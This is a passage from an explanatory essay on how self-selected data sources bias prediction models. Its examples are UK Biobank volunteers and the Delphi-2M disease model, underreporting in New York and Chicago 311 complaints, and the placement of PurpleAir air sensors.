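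In the vaccine surveys, ranking improved while calibration did not. Bradley and colleagues compared each large survey's ranking of the states with the CDC's, using a rank correlation that is 1 when two rankings agree fully and around 0 when they are unrelated. In late March, the correlation was 0.31 for the Facebook survey and 0.26 for the Household Pulse. By May it had risen to 0.78 and 0.74, although the surveys' estimates of uptake in the states were at least as far off as before. Some of the disagreement may come from the CDC's state figures, which lacked later corrections for slow reporting. Someone using the surveys to find the states with the lowest uptake would have done reasonably well in May but would have failed in March.

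### The dispute over representativeness

In *Why representativeness should be avoided*, Rothman, Gallacher and Hatch (2013) argue that researchers studying causes shouldn't seek a sample that resembles the target population. In their view, a representative sample leads to statements about a particular population, whereas science aims at general statements about nature. Reaching those requires controlling other influences, which is often easier in an unusual group. They point out that immunologists don't look for a representative sample of hamsters. They make an exception for opinion polls and public health, where the aim is to describe a specific population.

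Rothman (2014), in *Six Persistent Research Misconceptions*, adds the example of Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill's study of smoking and death among male British doctors. These doctors differed from other smokers in sex, class, ethnicity and much else, yet scientists rightly took the findings to apply widely. Rothman also argues that a representative sample is inefficient even for finding out whether an effect differs between groups. If a minority makes up 10% of the population, a study of 500 people from the minority and 500 from the majority can compare the two groups as precisely as a representative sample of about 2,800.

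Several of the invited replies largely agreed. Elwood (2013), in *On representativeness*, notes that doctors choose treatments using trials from other countries on patients diagnosed years earlier. He adds that representativeness is critical when measuring how often something occurs. Nohr and Olsen (2013), in *Epidemiologists have debated representativeness for more than 40 years*, write that once researchers have found a cause, its importance in a population depends on which other causes are present there.

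The main opponents, Ebrahim and Davey Smith (2013), argued in *Should we always deliberately be non-representative?* that unrepresentative volunteers can distort associations as well as rates. In a large American Cancer Society study of volunteers, people who drank heavily had a lower risk of stroke, although alcohol raises blood pressure, a major cause of strokes. Ebrahim and Davey Smith ask what kind of heavy drinker volunteers for a study of how lifestyle affects health. Such a volunteer is probably unusually healthy for a heavy drinker, and may not smoke and may exercise a lot, while the moderate drinkers in the study are more typical of moderate drinkers elsewhere.

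Another reply, by Lorenzo Richiardi and colleagues, used simulations to argue that this kind of bias is usually small. Ebrahim and Davey Smith object that the simulations allowed only one unmeasured cause of disease to affect participation, whereas the group's own survey data showed that several did. This criticism seems fair, and the collider example above shows why it matters how several influences combine. But Ebrahim and Davey Smith were too optimistic in expecting associations between genes and diseases to be mostly free of this bias. They thought genes were unlikely to affect who volunteers, but the finding about sex in UK Biobank and 23andMe suggests that some genes do affect it.

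In a rebuttal, Rothman and his co-authors repeated that describing a population's health may require a representative sample. They also argued that the way to help groups that researchers have neglected is to recruit extra members of those groups, whom a strictly representative sample would not include.

Chiolero proposes asking how transportable a finding is, meaning how well someone can use it to learn about a named target population, instead of whether the sample is representative. He treats transportability as a matter of degree. A highly transportable estimate can be applied as a number, while a less transportable one gives only a rough idea. To judge how transportable a finding is, researchers have to identify the characteristics that change the result, measure them, and compare how common they are in the study and in the target population.

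A trial that Rothman discusses for a different purpose shows how this works. Its 4,038 patients had diabetes, kidney disease and anaemia, and received either the drug darbepoetin alfa or a placebo. Among patients who had never had a stroke, 2% of the placebo group and 4% of the drug group had one during the trial. Among those with a previous stroke, the figures were 4% and 12%. The drug added two percentage points of risk for patients with no previous stroke and eight for the others. If these increases hold elsewhere, the average increase would be 2.6 points in a population where 10% of patients have had a stroke and 5 points where half have. A researcher can apply the result to another population only by knowing each trial patient's stroke history and how common previous strokes are in that population.

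Rothman's article also contains a case that fits awkwardly with his position on representativeness. Large observational studies had linked hormone treatment after menopause to less heart disease, but two randomised trials then found no benefit or an increased risk. A later reanalysis found that the treatment's effects varied with age and time since menopause, and that differences in these factors between the study populations could explain the conflict. Rothman uses the case to defend observational studies against the charge that they are inherently weak, but it also shows that the choice of participants can change the answer to a causal question.

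Rothman and his co-authors are right about mechanisms that work in much the same way in everyone, and about experiments that randomly assign volunteers to treatments, since volunteering then can't create a false link between treatment and outcome. Ebrahim and Davey Smith are right about observational studies, where the habit under study may affect who joins. Nobody in the debate disputes that estimating how common a need is requires donors who resemble the target population, or a sound way to correct for the difference.

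Neither side's position fully fits predictive models. A model can rank people well despite unusual donors, as Rothman's view would suggest, but its predicted rates describe a particular population. Chiolero's approach suits these models best because it takes the specific use into account. It departs from representativeness less than it seems to, since judging transportability still requires comparing donors with the target population on every characteristic that matters.

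That comparison is often impossible for data from search engines and social media, because nobody knows exactly whose behaviour the data record. Chiolero gives the example of searches for cancer terms, which tend to rise and fall with the number of cases in official registries. A health service still can't use them to work out how many people have cancer, because some searches reflect worry instead of illness, and the mix of people searching changes over time.

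## Biobank volunteers and the disease models trained on them

Unlike search data, UK Biobank allows a comparison between the people who joined and those who were invited, because its organisers kept a record of the invitations. They took names from National Health Service (NHS) registers and wrote to people in the chosen age range who lived within about 25 miles of an assessment centre in England, Wales or Scotland. Joining was easier for people who were well, because it required travelling to the centre, answering questions on a touchscreen, speaking to a nurse, and providing body measurements and samples of blood, urine and saliva.

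### How the donors differ from the population

The organisers kept the sex, month and year of birth, region and neighbourhood deprivation score of about 95% of the people invited. Fry and colleagues used these records to calculate that 6.4% of women joined, compared with 5.1% of men. Among people aged 60 and over, 9% joined, compared with 3% of those aged 40 to 44. Participation ranged from 9.6% in South West England to 4.3% in West Scotland.

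The invitation records contain no health information, so Fry and colleagues used the Health Survey for England, which interviews a random sample of the population each year. The table gives their figures for people aged 45 to 54.

| | Men, UK Biobank | Men, England | Women, UK Biobank | Women, England |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current smoker | 15% | 22% | 11% | 20% |
| Obese | 25.6% | 31.5% | 23.0% | 32.2% |
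| High blood pressure | 21.2% | 27% | 15.4% | 16% |
| Diabetes | 4.5% | 8.1% | 2.4% | 3.5% |
| Heart attack | 1.7% | 2.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Any cardiovascular disease | 4.6% | 10.9% | 2.4% | 10.3% |

The last row probably exaggerates the difference. It includes abnormal heart rhythms, which 5.7% of men in the survey reported, compared with 1.5% of men in UK Biobank. The gap is much smaller for heart attacks, which people are less likely to be unsure they have had. Fry and colleagues acknowledge that differences in question wording may have affected their comparisons. The survey is also small, so the 0.7% of women who had had a heart attack is only about eight women.

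Death rates show the largest reliable gap between UK Biobank volunteers and the general population, and they don't depend on how a survey question is worded. At ages 70 to 74, the death rate among volunteers was 46% below the national rate for men and 56% below it for women. The cancer rate at the same ages was only 12% lower for men and 18% lower for women. A planner who relied on the volunteers' rates would expect about half the true number of deaths but more than four-fifths of the true number of cancers, and would need a different correction for each.

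Donors can also differ from other people with the same habits or illnesses. Fewer donors smoked, but those who did often smoked more. Among male smokers aged 45 to 54, 46% of those in UK Biobank had at least 20 cigarettes a day, compared with 41% in the survey. Donors with schizophrenia, by contrast, have milder symptoms and better outcomes than Danish national registers would suggest, according to *Navigating Selection Bias in Genome-wide Association Studies (GWAS)*. A model trained on their data may underestimate both the rate of the disease and the severity of its course.

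### Which cancers are missing

Li, Dite and colleagues (2025), in *Cancer incidence inconsistency between UK Biobank participants and the population*, followed 466,163 donors who had no cancer when they joined. They calculated each donor's chance of a cancer diagnosis during follow-up, using national rates for people of the same sex, age and birth year. These chances added up to 52,840 expected cancers. The actual number, over a median of 12 years, was 47,535, or 10% fewer.

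Rates of individual cancers differed far more. Cervical, lung, head and neck, and oesophageal cancers were each more than 30% less common than expected, while prostate cancer and melanoma were about 20% more common. Li and colleagues suggest that health-conscious men more often ask for the blood test that detects prostate cancer, and that better-off people spend more time in the sun or have their moles checked more often. If testing explains the excess, a model trained on these diagnoses would partly predict who gets tested.

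Li and colleagues note that excluding people who had already had cancer may account for some of the shortfall, because it leaves a healthier group. But the exclusion can't easily explain why the ratio of actual to expected cancers varied with household income, which was 0.85 for donors with at least £52,000 and 0.97 for those with less than £18,000. The 0.97 is relative to the whole country, so it doesn't show that poorer donors were typical of poorer people. Poorer people who didn't join may well have had higher cancer rates than the national average, especially for cancers caused by smoking.

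These differences can make a good risk model look bad. Li and colleagues cite CanRisk-Prostate, which appeared to underestimate prostate cancer risk when researchers tested it in UK Biobank, where that cancer is unusually common. Models for lung and colorectal cancer appeared to overestimate risk there. Li and colleagues propose using their ratios to bring UK Biobank's cancer risks into line with national ones. That would correct the average, but the national rates they used were not broken down by deprivation, so the ratios can't show whether the corrected risks would be right for poor areas.

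### A genetic sign of self-selection

All these comparisons need outside data, but researchers can detect one kind of self-selection from the donors' data alone, using the false genetic association with sex mentioned earlier in UK Biobank and 23andMe. Pirastu, Cordioli and colleagues (2021) explain how it arises in *Genetic analyses identify widespread sex-differential participation bias*. Sons and daughters are equally likely to inherit any given variant on the chromosomes that don't determine sex, so those variants should be equally common in men and women. Suppose a variant slightly raises body weight, and heavier women are more reluctant to volunteer than heavier men. The variant will then be rarer among female donors than among male ones, and in a genetic analysis it will look as if it helps to make people male.

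Pirastu and colleagues studied 2.46 million customers of 23andMe and found 158 places on the non-sex chromosomes where variants were associated with sex. They then estimated how much of the variation in sex these chromosomes appeared to explain, which ought to be zero. The estimate was 3.0% in 23andMe and 2.3% in UK Biobank, both of which people must actively join. It was not distinguishable from zero in FinnGen in Finland, BioBank Japan, or iPSYCH, a Danish study that uses blood spots routinely taken from newborn babies. These three studies require little or no effort from participants, but they were also smaller, so a weak effect would have been harder to detect.

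Differences in mortality or laboratory error could also have produced the associations. If some variants killed more men than women, they would become rarer among surviving men. But the associations were about as strong in 23andMe customers aged 30 or under, and few people die of disease by that age. Laboratory error was a more serious possibility, because a probe designed for an ordinary chromosome can stick to a similar stretch of a sex chromosome. Of the 78 associated variants that 23andMe had measured directly, 18 might have been errors of this kind, and 49 passed all the quality checks.

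Researchers still disagree about how much laboratory error contributes to the genetic associations with sex in UK Biobank. *Amplification is the primary mode of gene-by-sex interaction in complex human traits* cites one study that attributed many of these associations to faulty probes, and another that found no sex-specific genetic influence on joining the biobank. *Participation bias in the UK Biobank distorts genetic associations and downstream analyses* found that weighting donors to resemble the population cut the apparent heritability of sex from 2.1% to 1.2%, although the weighted estimate was imprecise. Weighting shouldn't have much effect on errors from faulty probes, so self-selection probably accounts for part of the apparent heritability.

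Women in UK Biobank also carried more of the variants associated with long schooling than men did, even though they reported less schooling. Census data were consistent with this, since the gap in education between donors and the population was wider for women. The genetic difference was reversed in 23andMe, so a correction developed for one dataset could make another worse. Simulations by Pirastu and colleagues showed that this kind of selection could change which sex appeared to have the stronger link between diabetes and a genetic tendency to high weight. However, the method can't detect a trait that discourages men and women equally from taking part, so a dataset could pass this test and still have severe volunteer bias.

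### How Delphi-2M predicts disease

Shmatko and colleagues trained Delphi-2M on the records of 402,799 UK Biobank donors, 80% of the total, and kept the rest to check it. The model is a modified version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. A language model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next one. Delphi-2M does the same for medical histories, with diagnoses as tokens, each paired with the person's age when the diagnosis first appeared in the records. The model can predict 1,256 diagnoses and death. It also takes tokens for sex, body weight, smoking and alcohol as input but doesn't predict them.

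In a medical history, unlike in text, the time between entries matters. Ten years without a diagnosis is a good sign, but a list of diagnoses alone would not show it. Shmatko and colleagues therefore replaced GPT-2's encoding of each token's position with an encoding of the person's age, and inserted "no event" tokens at random, about one every five years.

For each possible event, the model produces a rate, λ. It treats the events as competing to happen first, which leads to two simple results:

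chance that event j comes next = λⱼ / (sum of all the rates)

average wait until the next event = 1 / (sum of all the rates)

Suppose a woman's yearly rates are 0.02 for a heart attack, 0.03 for diabetes and 0.15 for everything else. The rates add up to 0.20, so the average wait for her next event is five years, and the chance that it is a heart attack is 0.02/0.20, or 10%. Her chance of a heart attack within a year, if her rate stays the same, is 1 − e^(−0.02), or about 2%.

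Training adjusts the model to make the donors' next diagnoses, and the time before each one, as probable as possible. The rates it learns therefore come directly from how often donors received each diagnosis. If people with this woman's history had heart attacks at a rate of 0.02 in the population but 0.01 among donors, the model would learn 0.01.

The model can also simulate a person's future by drawing an event and a waiting time, adding them to the history and repeating. Shmatko and colleagues did this for donors from the age of 60. In the first year of simulation, about 17% of the simulated diagnoses were correct, compared with 12% to 13% for predictions from age and sex alone. The gain for individuals was modest, but across the whole group the simulated disease rates at ages 70 to 75 were close to the actual ones.

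Shmatko and colleagues also used the model to generate complete medical histories, then trained a second model only on these. The second model reached an average AUC of 0.74 on real donors, nearly as high as the original model's. The researchers present this approach as a way to protect privacy. But the generated histories reproduce the donors' disease rates, so a model trained on them could have UK Biobank's volunteer bias even if its developer never saw a donor's record.

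### What the model learned from the way the data were collected

Delphi-2M's histories begin at birth, but they include only people who lived long enough to join UK Biobank. For a man who joined at 60, the data include any diagnoses from his fifties, a decade in which he can't have died. If 10 in every 1,000 people die at the age of 55, and half the donors joined after that age, the data will include only five deaths at 55 per 1,000 donors, even if the donors are as healthy as everyone else. The recorded rates of diseases that kill quickly, such as some cancers, are also too low, because people who died of them before they could join are missing.

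People in the data can die only after they join, and staff recorded their weight, smoking and drinking on the day they joined. A model could therefore learn to predict a higher risk of death once someone's smoking habits are recorded, whatever those habits are. To prevent this, Shmatko and colleagues moved the tokens for these records to random dates between 20 years before enrolment and 40 years after it. They acknowledge that this probably also weakened the true effects of smoking, drinking and weight in the model.

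Gaps in the medical records also skew Delphi-2M's predictions. UK Biobank combines donors' own reports with records from general practitioners (GPs), hospitals, and cancer and death registers, but not every source is available for every donor. If a donor's hospital records are missing, so are all the diagnoses that only hospitals make. Delphi-2M learned this pattern, and for diseases that appear only in hospital records, it predicts rates about ten times higher on average for people who already have another hospital diagnosis. For septicaemia, a dangerous blood infection that hospitals diagnose in 93% of cases, the predicted rate is eight times higher.

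Part of that difference is real, since people who have been in hospital tend to be sicker, but Shmatko and colleagues think some of it comes purely from incomplete records. This matters to anyone who uses the model, because a patient whose hospital file failed to load would look like one who had never needed a hospital. This problem comes from the records, so collecting a perfectly representative group of donors would not solve it.

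### What the Danish test can show

Shmatko and colleagues then tested the model, without changing it, on 1.93 million people aged 50 to 80 in Denmark's national registers. Danes don't volunteer for these registers, so the test wasn't limited to people who chose to donate their data. The model used each person's records up to the start of 2016, and the researchers checked its predictions against diagnoses made in 2017. The average AUC across diseases was 0.67, compared with 0.69 in a similar test on later records from UK Biobank. Diseases that were easy to predict in one country also tended to be easy to predict in the other, with a correlation of 0.76.

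Shmatko and colleagues conclude that many of the patterns the model learned reflect how diseases develop, and that such models are "largely applicable across national healthcare systems". The model's results on nearly two million Danes are good evidence for this when it comes to ranking, because a model that had learned mostly quirks of British volunteers would have done much worse.

The small drop doesn't show that the predicted rates are right, because AUC measures only ranking. *A Vision Transformer for ECG-Based Detection of Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2026) describes a model that ranked patients well but overestimated their risk. The model looked for weak hearts in recordings of the heart's electrical activity and had an AUC of 0.878 on patients from outside its training data. It predicted an average risk of 28.4% for these patients, but only 8.7% had the condition. A simple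 rescaling lowered the average to 8.6% and left the AUC unchanged. The model overestimated risk because its training deliberately included extra cases, which had nothing to do with volunteers.

Shmatko and colleagues checked calibration among UK Biobank donors, and the predicted rates closely matched the actual ones. For Denmark, they give an AUC but no calibration result in the article's text. Yet they propose, among other uses, forecasting the amount of disease in a region or country to reveal communities whose future healthcare needs would otherwise go unmet, and such forecasts depend on accurate rates.

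Several things besides volunteering changed between the two tests, so the drop in AUC from 0.69 to 0.67 doesn't isolate the effect of volunteering on ranking. Denmark has different doctors, habits and coding practices. The Danish data lacked information on smoking, alcohol and weight, which the model had used in training. They also came from hospital registers, without the GP records and personal reports that UK Biobank includes. Any of these differences could have lowered the AUC, and a more varied population could have raised it, as in the home-care example.

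The hospital registers could also distort the predicted rates in a way that AUC would not detect. Delphi-2M predicts more hospital-diagnosed disease for people who already have a hospital diagnosis, as nearly every Dane with a medical history in the data does. The model might therefore predict too much hospital-diagnosed disease in Denmark, even though it learned from unusually healthy people. A cleaner test would use the GP, hospital and lifestyle records of British patients who never joined UK Biobank, and would compare predicted and actual rates separately for rich and poor areas.

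### Tests on ordinary patients

Researchers often test a biobank model on other donors from the same biobank. The risks predicted by *ITU-DESC* (2026), a dementia risk score, closely followed the actual risks in a held-back group of UK Biobank participants. In *Explainable temporal machine learning of multimorbidity trajectories after acute myocardial infarction*, Onoja, Elomaa and colleagues (2026) likewise used 80% of their UK Biobank patients for training and the other 20% for testing. Such tests can show whether a model has memorised its training data, but they can't reveal volunteer bias because the people in the test group are volunteers too.

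Testing existing risk scores on biobank volunteers suggests how large the problem might be. *Independent external validation and head-to-head comparison of guideline-recommended CVD risk prediction models* applied three established heart-risk scores to UK Biobank. The scores ranked donors about equally well, with AUCs between 0.68 and 0.75, but tended to overestimate risk. *External validation of the accuracy of cardiovascular risk prediction tools* found the same tendency in QRISK3, a score that British GPs use. If these scores are roughly right for ordinary patients, a model trained on UK Biobank would underestimate those patients' risk. But volunteering may not fully explain the overestimates, because preventive drugs and falling rates of heart disease can also make an older score predict too many cases.

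The most thorough recent attempt to deal with this is SCORE2-HF, a heart failure risk score. Kaptoge, Keene and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction of incident heart failure in individuals without prior cardiovascular disease*, used volunteer data for only part of the model. They used UK Biobank and 24 other studies, 611,778 people in all, to estimate how much each risk factor, such as smoking or diabetes, raises a person's relative risk. They then adjusted the model so that the absolute risk it predicted for each age group and sex matched the risk expected from European death statistics and the health records of more than 36 million people.

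Kaptoge and colleagues then tested the adjusted score on 1.2 million patients in English GP records. Its predictions were generally close to the actual rates, though it slightly overestimated risk for people under 70. They also tested PREVENT-HF, an American score, on the same patients. The two scores ranked people almost equally well, at 0.827 and 0.824 on a version of AUC that accounts for timing, but PREVENT-HF overestimated risk at all ages.

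This is encouraging, but the English population had contributed to the adjustment, so the test shows that the method works where good national records exist and is weaker evidence for places without them. The adjustment was also made only by age, sex and region of Europe. If volunteer bias differs between rich and poor people of the same age, as it seems to for cancer, the overall figures can be right while the predictions for poor areas are still too low. Kaptoge and colleagues did not set out to measure how wrong the score would have been without the adjustment.

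Models can become poorly calibrated when applied to a new data source, even if no patients volunteered their data. *Development and external validation of prediction algorithms to improve early diagnosis* describes cancer models built from English GP records. The models were well calibrated for other patients in the same database but overestimated the risk of every cancer in a second database. So if a biobank model fails in a hospital, its reliance on volunteers is not necessarily the cause.

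Models that rank people well outside the biobank are easier to find. *Machine learning for population-level risk prediction of future cholangiocarcinoma* (van Haag, Clusmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on UK Biobank to predict bile duct cancer from routine clinical information. Its AUC was 0.71 among UK Biobank donors from areas left out of training, 0.77 among patients in a Pennsylvania hospital biobank, and 0.80 in both the US research programme All of Us and Japanese insurance records covering 8.4 million people. An AUC can therefore rise when a model is used outside the biobank where it was trained, which is another reason not to treat a change in AUC as a measure of volunteer bias.

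About 1,060 per 100,000 people in the Pennsylvania data developed the cancer, compared with 9 per 100,000 in the Japanese data. Follow-up times differed, and the Pennsylvania group included only patients who had had a particular liver blood test, which doctors often order when they suspect a problem. Van Haag and colleagues had set the model's probabilities using UK Biobank and left them unchanged for the other groups. Those probabilities could be right in both places only if the model's few inputs explained most of the hundredfold difference.

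Developers often have no records from the target population to test a model on. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (Liu, Wang and Altman, 2026) presents a way to calculate how large a model's error could be in that population. The developer needs full population data on some of the characteristics that affect who joins, such as age and income, and only averages and spreads for the rest. The method first corrects for the characteristics with full data, then assumes the worst case for the others.

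Suppose a model is wrong for 10% of better-off donors and 20% of worse-off donors. Better-off people make up 80% of the donors but half of the population, so correcting for income raises the estimated error from 12% to 15%. Disability also affects who joins, but the developer doesn't know how common it is at each income level in the population. Among disabled donors, the model is wrong for 28% of the better-off and 40% of the worse-off. The worst case, in which everyone at both income levels is disabled, gives an upper limit of 34%, which is very cautious. In experiments on simulated and real medical data, Liu and colleagues found that their upper limit was close enough to the true error to be useful.

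The limit on error holds only if, among people who are alike in the characteristics that affect joining, those who join have the same mix of inputs and outcomes as those who don't. The method also doesn't allow the predicted disease to be one of those characteristics. If two women have the same age, income and disability status, but one doesn't join because of undiagnosed early heart failure, the assumption fails and the true error can exceed the limit.

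## Citizen reports and home sensors: what models infer about neighbourhoods

Researchers can use national registers to count the cancers or deaths missing from a biobank, but no city has a register of every pothole and fallen branch, so cities rely on residents' complaints. New Yorkers make more than 3 million a year through 311, the city's non-emergency reporting service. Officials use them to decide where to send inspectors, and developers use them to train models that predict where problems will occur.

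### Why a count of complaints is ambiguous

The number of problems in a city's records depends on how often problems occur and on the reporting rate, which is how often residents report each existing problem. Suppose every fallen branch lies in the street for ten days. In the north of a city, 100 branches fall in a year, and residents report each one an average of 0.1 times a day. In the south, 160 branches fall, but the reporting rate is only 0.05 a day. If reports arrive independently, the chance that a branch is reported at least once in ten days is 1 − e^(−0.1 × 10), or 63%, in the north and 1 − e^(−0.05 × 10), or 39%, in the south. Both areas have 63 branches on record, although 60% more fell in the south. A model trained on these records would treat the two areas as equally affected.

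Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, proved that the number of reports alone cannot separate how often problems occur from how often residents report them, however long the city collects the data. Earlier researchers often assumed that problems were equally common everywhere, or looked for an outside measure of them. One study of Kansas City used the city's road inspections to estimate how many potholes each area had, and found that poorer and minority neighbourhoods were less likely to report street conditions. Using an outside measure works, but each kind of problem needs a different one.

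Fairness checks based on complaints have the same weakness. *Scaling the Queue* (2026) describes a model that sorts New York complaints and a fairness measure that compares the share escalated in each neighbourhood. Suppose two neighbourhoods have 100 hazards each, but residents report 80 in one and 40 in the other. If the model escalates half the complaints in both, 40 hazards get fast treatment in the first and 20 in the second, yet the measure shows no disparity. *Scaling the Queue* acknowledges that its measure inherits differences in reporting unless someone corrects for them beforehand.

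### How duplicate reports reveal the reporting rate

When several people report the same branch, the city links their reports so that it doesn't treat one problem as several. Liu and colleagues realised that these duplicates contain the missing information. The first report proves that the problem exists. After that, the number of further reports depends only on the reporting rate and the time available, so:

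reporting rate = duplicate reports / total time under observation

Suppose a city tracks ten fallen branches for four days each after the first report, and receives four duplicate reports in total. The reporting rate is four reports over 40 incident-days, or 0.1 a day. If people reported branches at the same rate before the first report, the average delay between a branch falling and its first report is 1/0.1, or ten days. If the city also knew that branches lie in the street for ten days, it could work out that residents report 63% of them, so 63 branches on record represent about 100 that fell.

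The first report can't count towards the rate, because every problem on record has one. Including it would give 14 reports in 40 days, three and a half times the right answer. The estimate also depends on when the counting period ends. For New York, Liu and colleagues ended it at the first inspection or repair order, or after 100 days if neither had happened. The method still works if the city inspects a problem sooner because many people have reported it, but it fails if the period ends at the last report. In simulations with a true reporting rate of 2 a day, the correct version gave estimates of about 2, while ending the period at the last report gave about 9. Estimates based on the number of problems on record rose from 1.2 to 6.0 as the researchers made problems more common, although the reporting rate never changed.

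### Reporting rates in New York and Chicago

Liu and colleagues applied the method to 223,416 requests about street trees that New Yorkers made between mid-2017 and mid-2020. The parks department had inspected 63% of these and linked duplicates only for the inspected ones. After cleaning, 81,638 separate incidents remained. They used a regression to estimate how the reporting rate varied with the type of problem, the inspector's assessment of the risk, the condition and size of the tree, and the location.

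People reported serious problems sooner. For a hazardous tree in poor condition, the estimated average reporting delay was 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For a problem with roots, sewers or pavements, it was 111 days in Manhattan and 221 in Queens. The gap was wider between census tracts, areas of a few thousand people. After adjustment for the type of incident, residents of downtown Manhattan reported problems at about three times the rate of residents in Queens.

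Delays in reporting add to the city's own delays in making repairs. With both included, the most dangerous tree problems were typically resolved 2 days after they occurred in Manhattan and 14 days after they occurred in Queens. A map of complaints would not have shown where reporting was slow, because tracts with higher reporting rates had slightly fewer recorded incidents per tree. Anyone who used low counts to identify areas where residents were reluctant to report would often have chosen the wrong ones.

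Reporting was faster in New York tracts with higher incomes, more graduates, more white residents and denser populations, but each link was modest. A tract one standard deviation above average in income or in its share of graduates had a reporting rate only 4% to 5% higher. Much of the threefold difference between places must therefore come from other factors.

In Chicago, Liu and colleagues analysed incidents from 949,352 requests about street lights, potholes, water leaks and similar problems, and describe the results as largely consistent with New York's. As in New York, urgent problems drew faster reports, reporting rates differed widely between areas, and denser areas reported faster. However, two links reversed, as areas with higher incomes or more graduates had reporting rates about 5% lower. The share of white residents made no difference. The reversal may be due as much to the different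 kinds of problem in the two datasets, such as trees and potholes, as to differences between the cities. Either way, an official who used New York's income pattern to adjust Chicago's complaints would have made the data less accurate.

### Testing the estimated delays

Liu and colleagues had a rare chance to check their estimates after Tropical Storm Isaias, because they knew roughly when the damage had happened. The storm hit New York on 4 August 2020, and the parks department received 15,266 requests that day, up from about 200 on a normal day. The researchers measured the time from noon that day to the first report of each incident over the next ten days, and compared it with the delay their model predicted. They sorted the incidents into 30 groups by predicted delay. The groups' average predicted and actual delays had a correlation of 0.88, and the predictions were only slightly too long.

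For single incidents the correlation was only 0.20. Waiting times vary enormously by chance even when the estimated reporting rate is exactly right, so a low correlation doesn't necessarily mean the rates are wrong. But the method is much better at comparing kinds of problem or neighbourhoods than at estimating when a particular branch fell. The test also can't confirm delays of several months, because it covers only problems that people reported within ten days.

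The method assumes that different people report independently. A resident who called five times would be counted as five people, so Liu and colleagues used anonymised contact details to remove repeat callers where they could. Independence is plausible for a fallen tree that many strangers pass, but much less so for bed bugs in a flat or food poisoning after a shared meal, where the people affected are likely to talk to each other and few others could know. The method therefore cannot cover some of the most pressing needs.

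Self-selection can also bias the estimates in a less obvious way. Suppose half the broken pavements of a given type are on busy streets and half are in alleys that few people use. Those on busy streets are more likely to enter the data through a first report, and then to receive more duplicates. The estimated reporting rate will therefore be too high, both for the alleys and on average. The regression can adjust for this only if it includes the factors that make some places busier.

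### Adding inspections that nobody requested

Cities can also measure some problems directly. New York inspects and rates every street about once a year, whether or not anyone complains. *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) combines 9,615,863 reports about 139 kinds of problem, made between 2021 and 2023, with 1,041,415 inspections covering five kinds: streets, parks, rodents, food businesses and consumer complaints. It leaves out rodent inspections that seemed to respond to complaints, so that the ratings would not depend on who complained.

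A graph neural network learns about each item partly from the items connected to it, in this case neighbouring census tracts. The model first predicts an inspection rating for each tract and kind of problem. It then predicts whether anyone will make a report, using the rating and the tract's population density, income, education, age, race and share of renters. For this second step, it uses the actual rating where an inspection exists and its own predicted rating elsewhere. The actual ratings make it possible for the model to learn how much reporting differs between areas in equally bad condition.

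Balachandar and colleagues trained three versions of the model on 18 months of data and tested them on the following six months, repeating this for 13 overlapping periods. The table shows the average correlation between the predictions and what happened.

| Data used in training | Correlation with inspection ratings | Correlation with reports |
|---|---|---|
| Reports and inspections | 0.53 | 0.24 |
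| Inspections only | 0.52 | Not applicable |
| Reports only | 0.10 | 0.54 |

The combined model's predictions correlated 5.3 times more strongly with inspection ratings than those of the model trained on reports alone. But nearly all of that advantage came from the inspections, since adding more than nine million reports to them raised the correlation only from 0.52 to 0.53.

The model trained on reports alone predicted reports best. It had learned where people make reports, which turned out to be a poor guide to where conditions were bad. A developer who tested it only on later reports would have chosen it over the combined model.

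Reports became useful when inspections were scarce and the reports had some correlation with what inspectors found. The researchers tested this by discarding more and more of the inspections for one kind of problem at a time. For rodents, the predictions of the model trained only on inspections fell towards random guessing, while the combined model's predictions stayed correlated with the ratings. For the other four kinds, the reports-only model's predictions had correlations of 0.1 or less with the ratings, and adding reports helped little however few inspections remained. The combined model also benefited in this test from a built-in assumption that worse conditions lead to more reports. The rodent result may not hold elsewhere, since Balachandar and colleagues cite a study in Washington, D.C., in which rodent reports did not accurately predict inspection results.

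For the 134 kinds of problem without inspections, the model uses the average reporting behaviour it learned from the other five. This improved predictions in a test with artificial ratings, but the researchers had generated those ratings on the assumption that people report different problems in broadly similar ways. The test therefore doesn't show whether New Yorkers report noise and broken lifts the way they report rats. Finding out would require some inspections of noise and lifts.

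In the same study, richer tracts were more likely to report a problem in the same condition when the researchers considered income alone, but less likely when they included all the characteristics together. Education then had the strongest positive link with reporting. Older areas reported more in this study but less in Liu and colleagues' study of New York's trees. A fixed adjustment for income or age would be an unwise way to correct complaint data, because the direction of the link can change with the problem, the city and the other variables in the model.

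Inspections avoid that guesswork because they record the condition of places whether or not anyone complained. A limited number of them can serve as a reference sample for interpreting a much larger set of volunteered reports. The inspections need to cover the same kind of problem as the reports, and the city has to choose where to inspect without relying on complaints. Even then, two inspectors may rate the same street differently.

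### Where households put air sensors

A person decides once to buy and install a home air sensor, which then reports continuously. PurpleAir, an American company, sells sensors for about $180 to $250 that measure fine particles (PM2.5), an air pollutant that causes serious illness when inhaled. Each sensor publishes its readings online unless the owner opts out. Official monitors are more accurate, but the United States has only about one for every 750 square miles.

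Chung and Rohr (2026), in *PurpleAir Sensor Deployment Trends and Uncertainties*, counted 17,474 public outdoor sensors in the United States, including 7,138 in California and 10 in Mississippi. Most sensors nationwide had been online for more than three years, but very few had reasonably complete readings for that long.

Within California, the sensors are concentrated where the air is cleaner. Graff Zivin, Krebs and Neidell (2024), in *Private Adoption of Public Good Technologies*, studied the network as it grew from 947 outdoor sensors in January 2019 to 7,506 in December 2021. They took pollution levels from satellite-based estimates, which also cover places where nobody owns a sensor. Other things being equal, a census tract had 33% more outdoor sensors for each microgram per cubic metre less pollution. It had 4% more for each extra $10,000 of household income, and 28% more if its share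 of graduates was ten percentage points higher. Before adjusting for income and education, tracts with a Black or Hispanic share ten points higher had about 10% fewer sensors. Yet such places often have a greater need for information. *Leveraging Citizen Science and Low-Cost Sensors to Characterize Air Pollution Exposure* cites a national study in which ethnic minorities were more than twice as likely as non-Hispanic white people to be exposed to higher pollution.

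Suppose two districts have equal populations. The cleaner one has 20 sensors reading 8 micrograms, and the dirtier one has 5 sensors reading 12. The average across sensors is 8.8, but the average across residents is 10. Giving the districts equal weight would fix this, but if a third district had no sensors, a model would still have to estimate its pollution from readings taken elsewhere.

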